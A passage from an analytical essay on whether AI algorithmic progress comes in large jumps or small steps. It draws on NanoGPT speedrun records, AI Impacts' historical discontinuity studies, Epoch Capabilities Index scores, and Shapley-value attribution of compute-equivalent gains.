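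METR noted that the method works best when progress is fairly smooth, because irregular breakthroughs make it hard to estimate the returns to human and agent effort. Its data seemed to meet that condition. Training time had fallen 57% since about record 19, and no single record in that period had cut it by more than 8%.

### Two records that dwarfed the others

The pattern changed in 2026, after METR's data ended. Brunborg's list has 74 cuts in training time between January 2025 and the 67.6-second record. Half were 1% or less, and only five were more than 4%. The next record reduced the time by 41%, to 39.9 seconds. In October 2026 Brunborg reduced it by another 83%, to 6.7 seconds, a larger proportional gain than all other records since the start of 2025 combined.

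The table shows how these two records changed the lumpiness of the contest, starting each time from January 2025.

| Last record included | Combined speedup | Log share of the largest step |
|---|---|---|
| 67.6 seconds | 3.2 times | 7% |
| 39.9 seconds | 5.4 times | 31% |
| 6.7 seconds | 32 times | 51% |

A long run of small steps is weak evidence of how large the rare ones can be. A forecaster who measured lumpiness before the two large records would have found a very smooth field, based on dozens of steps. Starting the count in May 2024 would put Brunborg's share at 30%, because it would then include the large early gains from imported ideas.

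Brunborg's method uses the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle while the H100 chips did the training. They build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, listing which tokens followed each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This helps because a model learns little from a passage it has seen only once or twice. On passages such as an excerpt from *Moby-Dick*, the loss was between 3.4 and 4.6 without hints and below 0.2 with them. Most of the overall gain came from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

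At METR's rate of 16 hours per 1%, a gain of this size would take about 2,800 hours of work, far more than METR's estimate for the whole contest up to April 2026. That rate describes the usual small changes well enough, but it almost certainly doesn't apply to a step like this one. Multiplying it by the size of a breakthrough doesn't measure how hard the breakthrough was to find.

The idea also had predecessors. In early 2026 a contestant cut the time by 5% by storing extra information for pairs of tokens, and the 39.9-second record included a much larger table, with 84.6 million rows for short sequences of tokens. It is unclear how much of the 83% belongs to these earlier steps, and Kuznets raised the same question about the spinning machine. The hints may have differed little from the tables and still had a very large effect.

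The 39.9-second record is harder to interpret because it combines at least six changes, including new rules for adjusting the parameters, a shallower network and less precise arithmetic in parts of the calculation. If the six had contributed equally, each would have cut the time by about 8%, as much as the largest of the 74 earlier cuts. So whether the speedrun has had two big lumps in a row, which would be Hanson's stronger kind of evidence, depends on how this contestant grouped the changes into entries.

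How people group changes into submissions affects smaller records too. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, adjusting how far back each layer looks saved about four seconds over four separate submissions. One of those submissions also contained parts of two other improvements. Someone who submits each change alone therefore makes progress look smoother than someone who submits several together.

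Some gains may depend on the size of the model or on the machine. The same account describes a puzzling saving of about 1.5 seconds from using 56 or 72 of a certain kind of adjustable number instead of 64, perhaps because of how the chips read memory. That choice is unlikely to help anyone train a different model. Brunborg's hints may also matter less for a large model, which trains on far more text and can remember more of it. The contest may miss ideas that help only at large scale.

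## How far ahead of its trend did an innovation jump?

A speedrun record shows how much faster a new program is than the last one, but not whether observers should have expected a gain that large. The research group AI Impacts compared many technologies with their earlier trends to find out how often progress jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) defines a discontinuity as an abrupt jump far above the earlier trend and measures its size by how many years earlier the new level arrived than the trend predicted.

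### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure. A researcher chooses a measure of performance, such as the cotton that one worker can gin in a day, and collects the best known value at each date. For each new record, the researcher then works out the earlier rate of progress, usually by assuming either a fixed gain every year or a fixed percentage gain. The size of the discontinuity in years is

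(new value − previous value) ÷ yearly gain − years since the previous value.

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year and now reaches 800. The rise of 200 equals 100 years of progress at that rate, but only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. For percentage growth, the same formula works on the logarithms of the values.

AI Impacts counts a jump as substantial if it is at least ten years ahead of trend and as large if it is at least a hundred years ahead. It also calls a jump robust if a researcher judged that the new value clearly broke with a well-established trend. Many jumps fail this test because the earlier data are so sparse or noisy that almost any new value could look surprising.

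The method measures every jump in years, so it can compare a ship with an explosive. But it measures how unexpected a step was, not how large it was. If a technology stands still for a century and then gains everything the trend had predicted for that century, the jump scores zero. A field that advanced only in big, evenly spaced steps would be very lumpy and might still show no discontinuities.

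### The first nuclear weapons

An explosive's strength for its weight is the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same work as one kilogram of it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), a summary by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, puts the best explosives at about 0.5 at the start of a thousand-year period and about 2 at the end, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, reached about 4,500. That is about 11 doublings from 2, or roughly 5,600 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, which uses the detailed data, gets around 7,000 years.

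The number of years depends heavily on the shape of the trend line. With the same rounded figures, a straight line rises by 0.0015 a year, which would put the bomb about 3 million years ahead. AI Impacts found a jump of more than 3,000 years with every trend line it tried, so the conclusion that the jump was large still holds.

The early nuclear bombs were thousands of years ahead of trend in explosive power by weight, but they were probably no advance at all in cost, although the price data are too thin to fit a trend. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Building one more of the early bombs cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the bombs made by 1946. A 2013 plan for 3,000 weapons implied about $400 a ton.

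AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests one explanation, which is that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and there are many small ones to find. The bomb also came with a sudden rise in effort. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* reports that the United States spent roughly 1% of a year's economic output on it over a few years, so the idea of nuclear fission alone can't account for the 7,000-year jump.

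### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only 20 of the 88 were robust. Ten events produced a jump that was both robust and large:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
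| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
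| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

On average, these robust large jumps supplied 16% of a trend's total progress on a log scale. They appeared in 32% of the trends.

Both figures are too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It gathered about ninety suggestions from acquaintances, social media, a cash bounty and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, then studied those for which it could find data. It therefore offers the results as a loose upper bound. There is also some bias the other way, because the data for some trends cover only a short period and would not show earlier or later jumps.

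The count of 88 comes from only 63 separate events, because one event can break several related trends at once. For example, the study tracked four overlapping measures of the tallest structure. The count is also noisy. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear more than a thousand years ahead of their trend, perhaps only because no record of the machines before them has survived.

Whether an innovation shows a jump can depend on how a researcher defines the measure. The telegraph of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The 2,085-year jump therefore applies only to short messages.

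The size of a jump depends on the trend line used, as the steamship *Great Eastern* shows. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no complete series for the largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the British navy's biggest warships, which had been nearly as large as any ship afloat. Assuming steady growth, the steamship was about 400 years early. But warship size had been growing along an accelerating curve that pointed to infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, and on that curve the jump shrinks to between 11 and 13 years. The curve fitted the past well but then failed, since by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years, so it is a weak reason to dismiss the jump. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years despite its lead in size.

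### When jumps occur

Grace looked for patterns in where the jumps appeared, including jumps that were not robust. By far the strongest pattern was that jumps were more common in trends for product features, meaning qualities such as a ship's size that are desirable but not the main point. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. This fits the suggestion that progress is smoother where people try hardest, although Grace did not test that directly.

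Four of the ten big events concern speed across the Atlantic, where the need for a minimum range held back progress in speed. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only about six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners if it could have crossed, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes became faster and flew further every year, but they didn't affect the transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles, by which time it was around four times as fast as the best liner. Someone who had tracked the speed and range of planes could have seen the jump coming, and the same is true of missiles.

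Jumps also tend to accompany a change in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate had changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a warning of further fast progress.

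Fame was a poor guide to how far an innovation jumped ahead of its trend. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, one of the main diseases it was first used to treat. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was at most 10 to 25 years ahead, and the data are unreliable. AlexNet was not ten years ahead of the trend from the previous two years of the same competition, although two years is a very short trend. Computer chess ratings did not jump substantially between 1984 and 2018. Most discontinuities came after 1800, perhaps because later records are better.

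### Was Claude Fable 5.2 a discontinuity?

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI fixed the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It intended a 10-point rise to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so a straight trend line is a reasonable choice.

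Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain is about 4.3 months of progress. Astra had come out about two months earlier, in early September, so Fable 5.2 was only about two months ahead of trend. AI Impacts would not call this a discontinuity, because its lowest cutoff is ten years.

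The same calculation for earlier records shows how ordinary the step was. It uses the 6-point trend for o1-mini, the first reasoning model on the list, and the 14-point trend for the rest.

| Record | Gain over previous record | Months of progress | Months since previous record | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 2.8 | 10.5 |
| o1, December 2024 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
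| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 5 | 4.3 | About 2 | About 2 |

Fable 5.2's lead is bigger when measured from the long-run trend instead of the previous record, because Astra was already about three months ahead of the trend when it came out. A straight line through the 13 record scores from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 predicts about 168 for 9 November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored six points above that, which put it about five months ahead of the trend.

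These leads are no larger than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a recent record-holder is about six points wide, which equals five months of progress. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported a score of 166 for Astra, which had become 169 by November, a revision equal to more than two months of progress. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra is probably real, since Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored only about three points lower. The size of the gap in months is much less certain.

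As with the bomb, the size of the jump depends on the measure. In Lee's analysis, Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone. On software engineering it scored 164, below Fable 5.1's 167, so it did not raise the record.

Reasoning models were a bigger break, but its size depends heavily on which trend is used. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data going back to 2021, found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024, which would make o1-mini about seven months early. AI Impacts takes the average rate of progress between an early point and the latest one. Applied from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the record before o1-mini, that rule gives only 3 points a year, which would make o1-mini about two years early. Epoch AI also compared trend lines and found that a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast fitted best, though several other curves fitted nearly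 as well. Grace found the same combination of a jump and a new growth rate in the older technologies.

Ten years is a poor cutoff for a field moving as fast as AI. At 14 points a year, an innovation would have to jump 140 points to meet it, almost three times the rise from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2. Even the speedrun record that cut training time by 83% equaled less than two years of the contest's earlier progress. Reporting the lead in months and comparing it with the leads of earlier records is more informative.

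### A model release is not an idea

A jump on the index shows how far a finished product moved the record, but a product combines many changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and large bets on the main training run, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and alignment. OpenAI could also have used more compute or better data than before. The score doesn't separate these factors, so a two-month lead could come from one brilliant idea, a dozen ordinary ones or a bigger budget. Measuring the compute-equivalent gain of a single algorithm requires an experiment that holds everything else fixed.

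The trend also mixes the effects of innovation and greater compute. Compute has been growing quickly, so a release that kept pace with the trend would already include a large increase in spending.

The measured lead also depends on when a company chooses to release its model. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.2 back until January 2027, the same model would have been on trend relative to Astra, with a lead of zero. A company can therefore have a large lead inside its own laboratory that never appears on the index.

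Even a real lead on the index may not carry over to other tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the top two models on the index on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard it expects of its employees.

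## Which measure could track the lumpiness of AI progress?

Measuring how lumpy AI progress is requires dividing total progress among separate ideas, and few measures of innovation allow that. The table shows how well each measure meets the conditions for a usable one: a stated unit and baseline, sizes that add up to the total, a quick result, resistance to gaming, and the same answer however people describe the work.

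| Measure | Unit and baseline | Adds up | Quick | Hard to game | Same however described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent law's obviousness test | Baseline only | No | No | Partly | No |
| Forward citations | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Share-price reaction to a patent | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Unusual combinations of sources | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| CD index | Partly | No | No | No | No |
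| Similarity to later patents | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Description length given the prior art | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Language-model perplexity | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Expected cost of the search | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Hours of human work | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Rediscovery by an AI agent | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Years ahead of trend | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
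| Compute-equivalent gain | Yes | Yes, after correcting for overlap | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. Citations are easy to add up, but the total counts references, not the size of an advance. If citations mostly follow rank, the top paper receives the same share of them in every field, however lumpy the field's progress is. Expected cost is an excellent measure in theory, but researchers seldom record the odds it depends on. Hours of work are easier to collect, but they measure effort rather than progress. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the hours behind a record had no clear relationship to the time it saved, so a field could need steady effort and still advance in jumps.

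Compute-equivalent gain is only partly resistant to gaming because the inventor of a method usually decides how carefully to tune the old one. Gundlach and colleagues found that papers introducing a method reported much larger gains than later papers that used it as a baseline, and larger gains than the team measured in its own experiments. The measure also depends somewhat on how the work is described, because splitting a method into several papers makes its largest step smaller.

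Compute is still the best candidate for measuring lumpiness. It can show whether savings in compute came from a few steps, but not how improbable those steps were.

### Log shares at two compute budgets

Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 at 2023 compute budgets. The table divides this gain among their steps.

| Change | Gain | Natural logarithm | Log share |
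|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer in place of the LSTM | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Growing model size and text in equal proportion (the Chinchilla correction) | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts | 2 | 0.69 | 9% |
| Newer Transformer components, taken together | About 1.3 | 0.26 | 3% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 8.12 | 100% |

The Transformer's share is ln 352 ÷ ln 3,360, or 5.86 ÷ 8.12, which is 72%. The two largest steps together hold 88%.

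The 352-fold gain comes from a long extrapolation, but the Transformer's share of the total log gain varies much less than the gain does. In one check, the researchers made the difference between the slopes of the two scaling curves 25% larger or smaller, while holding fixed the loss measured at 10<sup>16</sup> operations. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If the other gains stay the same, the Transformer's share ranges only from 64% to 78%.

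A harsher check, which also changed the predicted losses at tested budgets, gave totals from 17 to 2.16 million. If the total were 17, the Transformer would account for only a 1.8-fold gain, and the Chinchilla correction would be the largest step. That case is hard to believe because it contradicts the measurements.

A smaller problem is in the bottom row of changes. Gundlach and colleagues treat the fitted exponents for the modern Transformer (−0.093) and the version with older components (−0.089) as nearly the same. But over the seven orders of magnitude between the smallest comparison and 2023 budgets, a difference of 0.004 would roughly double the estimated gain from the newer components. If that increase were taken out of the Transformer's 352, its share would fall to about 64%.

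At a small compute budget, the total gain is far lower, but progress isn't clearly smoother. With about 10<sup>15</sup> operations, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM and 1.33 times as efficient as the Transformer with older components. The original switch from the LSTM to the Transformer therefore improved efficiency about 5.9-fold, which is 86% of the total gain on a log scale (ln 5.9 ÷ ln 7.9).

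The 86% figure depends on the method of comparison and on which steps are counted. It comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. Comparing individual training runs gave a 5.9-fold gain in total and 2.7-fold for the newer components, which leaves 2.2-fold for the switch, or only 44% of the total on a log scale. Both designs were trained with AdamW, so the total also omits the earlier move from a simpler training rule to AdamW. Including that 1.67-fold gain in the fitted figures lowers the 86% to 69%. The largest step therefore probably accounts for between about two fifths and nine tenths of the progress at small scale, and progress is lumpy at any share in that range.

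### Why does the speedrun look smoother?

Progress in the speedrun was much less lumpy. METR (2026) covered 77 records that together gave a 31-fold speedup, and the largest step had a log share of about 10%. The two very large records later in 2026 raised the largest share to 30%, counting from the start of the contest, which is still less than half of the Transformer's 72%. The difference could come from the scale of the experiments, the period or how people grouped changes into steps.

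The Transformer was also the largest step in nearly every version of the small-budget sum, so scale mainly affects how large that step is. The contest disadvantages ideas that need large budgets, because each faster record leaves less compute for the next idea. But *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found no strongly scale-dependent change among the records. Gains were similar in the contest's small track and in its track for a model nearly three times as large.

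The choice of period matters much more. The contest began seven years after the Transformer appeared, and its starting program already used one. Gundlach and colleagues measured an advantage of up to 29-fold for the Transformer over the LSTM, without extrapolation. If the contest had started from an LSTM and its record included a 29-fold step before the 31-fold speedup, the largest share would rise from 10% to about 50%. This is a crude estimate, because the two studies used different texts and targets.

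Much of the rest comes from how the changes are grouped. Without the Transformer, the 2012–2023 list has a 9.5-fold gain, and the Chinchilla correction accounts for 58% of it, partly because the list is so short. The speedrun, by contrast, has a separate entry for a change that saved half a second. The results in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* suggest that the short list is incomplete. For 2019 to 2023, the listed changes predict a 2.85-fold gain at small scale, whereas the speedrun's average pace would have given 6.8-fold over the same number of years. Some of the gap may come from tricks that work only in the speedrun, and some probably comes from many small innovations that nobody tested.

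The reverse problem is that the Transformer counts as one step although its inventors combined several ideas. If it consisted of five equally valuable parts, each would account for 14%, and the Chinchilla correction, at 16%, would become the largest step. Even the speedrun's clear entries raise such questions. Station, an AI system, found that the compiled code had silently ignored a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Fixing such a bug saves time, but whether the fix counts as an innovation depends on the rule used.

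### A procedure that could settle it

Two researchers with different views on lumpiness should be able to agree on the following steps before either knows the answer.

1. **Define a step.** One workable rule is any change that an experimenter can switch off while leaving a model that still trains. Take the list of steps from complete published recipes, because a list of famous ideas favours big ones.
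2. **Fix the comparison.** Choose the reference algorithm, several compute levels and the performance target in advance. The reference should be the best method at the start of the period. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that an easier or harder target could change the measured pace of progress in image recognition by about a factor of ten.
3. **Rerun the old and new methods with equal care.** For each design, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes, and each trial used 5% of the full training text. A public contest to find better settings for the LSTM would be a good further check.
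4. **Measure the joint gain and divide it.** Train versions with different combinations of the steps, then use Shapley values to share out the total.
5. **Report the largest shares with a range.** The range should cover repeated runs, other reasonable groupings and any extrapolation. The share of the two or three largest steps is worth reporting too, because it changes less when somebody splits one step in two.

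The Shapley value of a step is the amount it adds to the logarithm of the total gain, averaged over every order in which the steps could be added. In an invented example, A is a new network design, B is a better training rule, and C is a way of preparing text that helps only the new design. Alone, A, B and C give gains of 2x, 1.5x and 1x. A and B together give 2.4x, A and C give 4x, B and C give 1.5x, and all three give 4.8x.

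| Order of adding | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Average on a log scale | 2.53 | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| Log share | 59% | 19% | 22% |

The three averages multiply to 4.8, as they should. If researchers had found the steps in the order A, B, C and credited each step with the gain it produced when found, A and C would have received 44% each. The Shapley method gives A more because C is useless without A.

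A historian may prefer to assign credit using the order in which innovations actually appeared, since that is what people experienced. For lumpiness, the Shapley division is safer, because the result doesn't change if two laboratories publish in a different order. Erdil and Besiroglu used it to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a network from 2015, the method credited 65% of the improvement to algorithms and 35% to compute. Between AlexNet and a much larger Transformer for images, it credited 44% each to algorithms and compute, and 12% to data.

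The method requires 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations for *n* steps, so six steps need 64 and ten need 1,024. A full set of model sizes took Gundlach and colleagues about 12 hours on eight older Nvidia chips. At that rate, 64 combinations would take 32 days and 1,024 would take about a year and a half. Researchers can reduce the computation by sampling some of the orders at random. Even so, nobody could do this at the size of the leading models, so the most reliable shares would come from amounts of compute far below those that matter most to forecasters.

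### What the procedure would miss

The largest gap in the data is unpublished work. Suppose the public steps in some period together give a tenfold gain, and each of ten steps contributes an equal 10% of it on a log scale. If one company also has a secret method that gives a further tenfold gain, the largest step's true share is 50%.

Outsiders can sometimes tell that a company is ahead without knowing why. In the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a reader compared Gopher, a 2021 language model from DeepMind, with two open families of models from 2023. Gopher reached the same score on a test of everyday common sense with about a tenth of the compute, and no method in its paper clearly explained the difference. The post's writer replied that DeepMind had trained on about twenty times as much text from books. The advantage could have come from the books or from an unpublished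 method, and outsiders can't run the experiment that would show which. Companies could publish the sizes of their gains without describing the methods. That would be enough to calculate log shares, but somebody would have to check the figures.

When an innovation opens up a new ability, its gain is undefined, as AlexNet's was. Leaving it out makes progress look too smooth, so it is better to record a lower bound. For example, if the old method still fails with 1,000 times the compute, the innovation's gain is at least 1,000-fold. If the other steps have a combined gain of 100-fold, it accounts for at least 60% of the progress on a log scale.

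Even a lower bound needs a test that measures the new ability. Forethought notes that trial-and-error training on problems with checkable answers seems to work poorly for models below a certain size, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce success. The main benefit may be that the model copes better with unfamiliar problems, and Forethought knows of no agreed public way to measure that. Gundlach and colleagues compare such changes to new types of vehicles and new roads, which a table of fuel efficiency would leave out.

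Steady compute growth can also hide a lump by spreading one idea's gains over several years. The Transformer's estimated advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 compute and 352-fold at 2023 compute. The idea didn't change, but its advantage grew by about 29% a year. The Transformer accounts for 72% of the progress from 2012 to 2023. About 53% of the total progress arrived at once in 2017, and the other 19% arrived gradually over the next six years. A researcher who looked only at the years after 2017 would miss the jump. Reporting shares at fixed compute levels, and the growth from scaling separately, would avoid this problem.

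### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that popular estimates of "algorithmic progress" mix things that behave differently. He acknowledged having no experience training language models, and he revised the post after specialists objected. His five categories help show which steps a compute measure can include.

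| Kind of progress | Examples | How Byrnes sizes it |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Transformer, mixture-of-experts, training rules | The Transformer, the Chinchilla correction, and less than 10-fold since 2018 |
| Handling longer texts | Attention designs that need less memory | Very important, but he has no figure |
| Fitting the software to the hardware | FlashAttention, less precise arithmetic | Perhaps 20-fold against a crude first version, with a ceiling |
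| Data | Paid experts, filtering, text from stronger models | Large on tests of ability, but he has no overall figure |
| New kinds of training and use | Human ratings, long reasoning, images and sound | Not measurable as efficiency |

The first version of Byrnes's post estimated the gain in the core algorithm at 3- to 5-fold. He raised the estimate to about 10-fold after readers pointed to techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. One reader listed more than a dozen from recent Chinese models and argued that Muon alone gave about a twofold gain. One of the researchers replied that their study stopped in mid-2023 and deliberately left out such methods.

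There is good evidence for a ceiling in the third category. A company can't use more than 100% of its chips' theoretical speed, and the same reader collected figures for five large training efforts between 2019 and 2025 that ranged only from 30% to 55%.

Byrnes connects his account to an older dispute between two views of machine learning. One view, which he loosely associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that people who try something quickly get close to the best that the available data and hardware allow. In 2018 Christiano thought that twenty good graduate students from 1990, given the tools of 2017, could nearly match the leading results in about three years. The other view is that thousands of person-years of discoveries add up to an enormous gain. Byrnes leans towards the first view, with an exception for rare new paradigms. This implies that progress comes in lumps, each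 followed by a short burst of refinement, and it leads him to expect a sudden jump if something replaces today's language models.

The speedrun partly supports him. Its first 82 records took an estimated 1,650 hours of human work, about one person-year, not counting the outside research that contestants borrowed. But it also counts against him, because contestants kept finding large gains long after the early burst. The record time has fallen about 400-fold from the original 45 minutes, and the last huge step came more than two years after the contest began.

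### Are smooth forecasts safe?

Forecasters often assume that algorithms improve by a fixed percentage a year. Several kinds of estimate, each with different flaws, support this assumption by pointing to gains of several-fold a year. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, also notes that AI capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, so the trend can't come entirely from scaling up a few old ideas.

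The assumed rate of efficiency improvement matters a lot for models of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do AI research speed up their own improvement. These models depend on a number called the returns to research. It is 1 if doubling all past research effort doubles efficiency, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. Published estimates, which assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, fall on both sides of 1. At Ho's preferred rate of tenfold a year, the same history of research effort would give returns about twice as high. But Ho also thinks these models overlook how much past progress depended on growing compute, which lowers the estimate. On balance, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before, though still possible.

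Byrnes disputes the rates themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes finds even a 3,000-fold gain unbelievable and suspects that some of it counts hardware gains twice. Readers replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, which may be higher than in the past. But Amodei also described uneven progress, saying that companies occasionally find a tenfold multiplier. Three of those would make up 86% of a 3,000-fold gain on a log scale.

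Byrnes also says that the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues reported is an artefact of compute growth. A reader objected that their data include models of different sizes from the same years, so the formula should in principle be able to separate better algorithms from greater scale. But the reader added that compute and time are so closely correlated that the results are very noisy. Both points seem right, so the rate is uncertain but not refuted.

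Forethought concludes from the same evidence that past progress at fixed compute could understate future progress as well as overstate it, because larger budgets may make new ideas workable.

An average rate of progress, even a correct one, doesn't show how lumpy the progress was. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach compared the speedrun with the 2012–2023 reconstruction at a fixed 10<sup>18</sup> operations and found yearly gains of 1.61-fold and 1.58-fold. The speedrun's gains came mostly from small steps, while nearly all of the reconstruction's came from the Transformer. He called the agreement "suspiciously close", and it may be partly luck.

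An invented example shows how the average rate of progress alone can mislead a forecaster. In a smooth field, efficiency rises 1.6-fold every year, so it will be about 10 times higher in five years. In a lumpy field with the same long-run average, small steps raise efficiency 1.15-fold a year, and a 50-fold breakthrough arrives at random about once every twelve years. After five years, there is a 66% chance that no breakthrough has come and efficiency has only doubled, and a 34% chance that it has risen at least 100-fold, so the 10-fold rise forecast from the average almost never happens.
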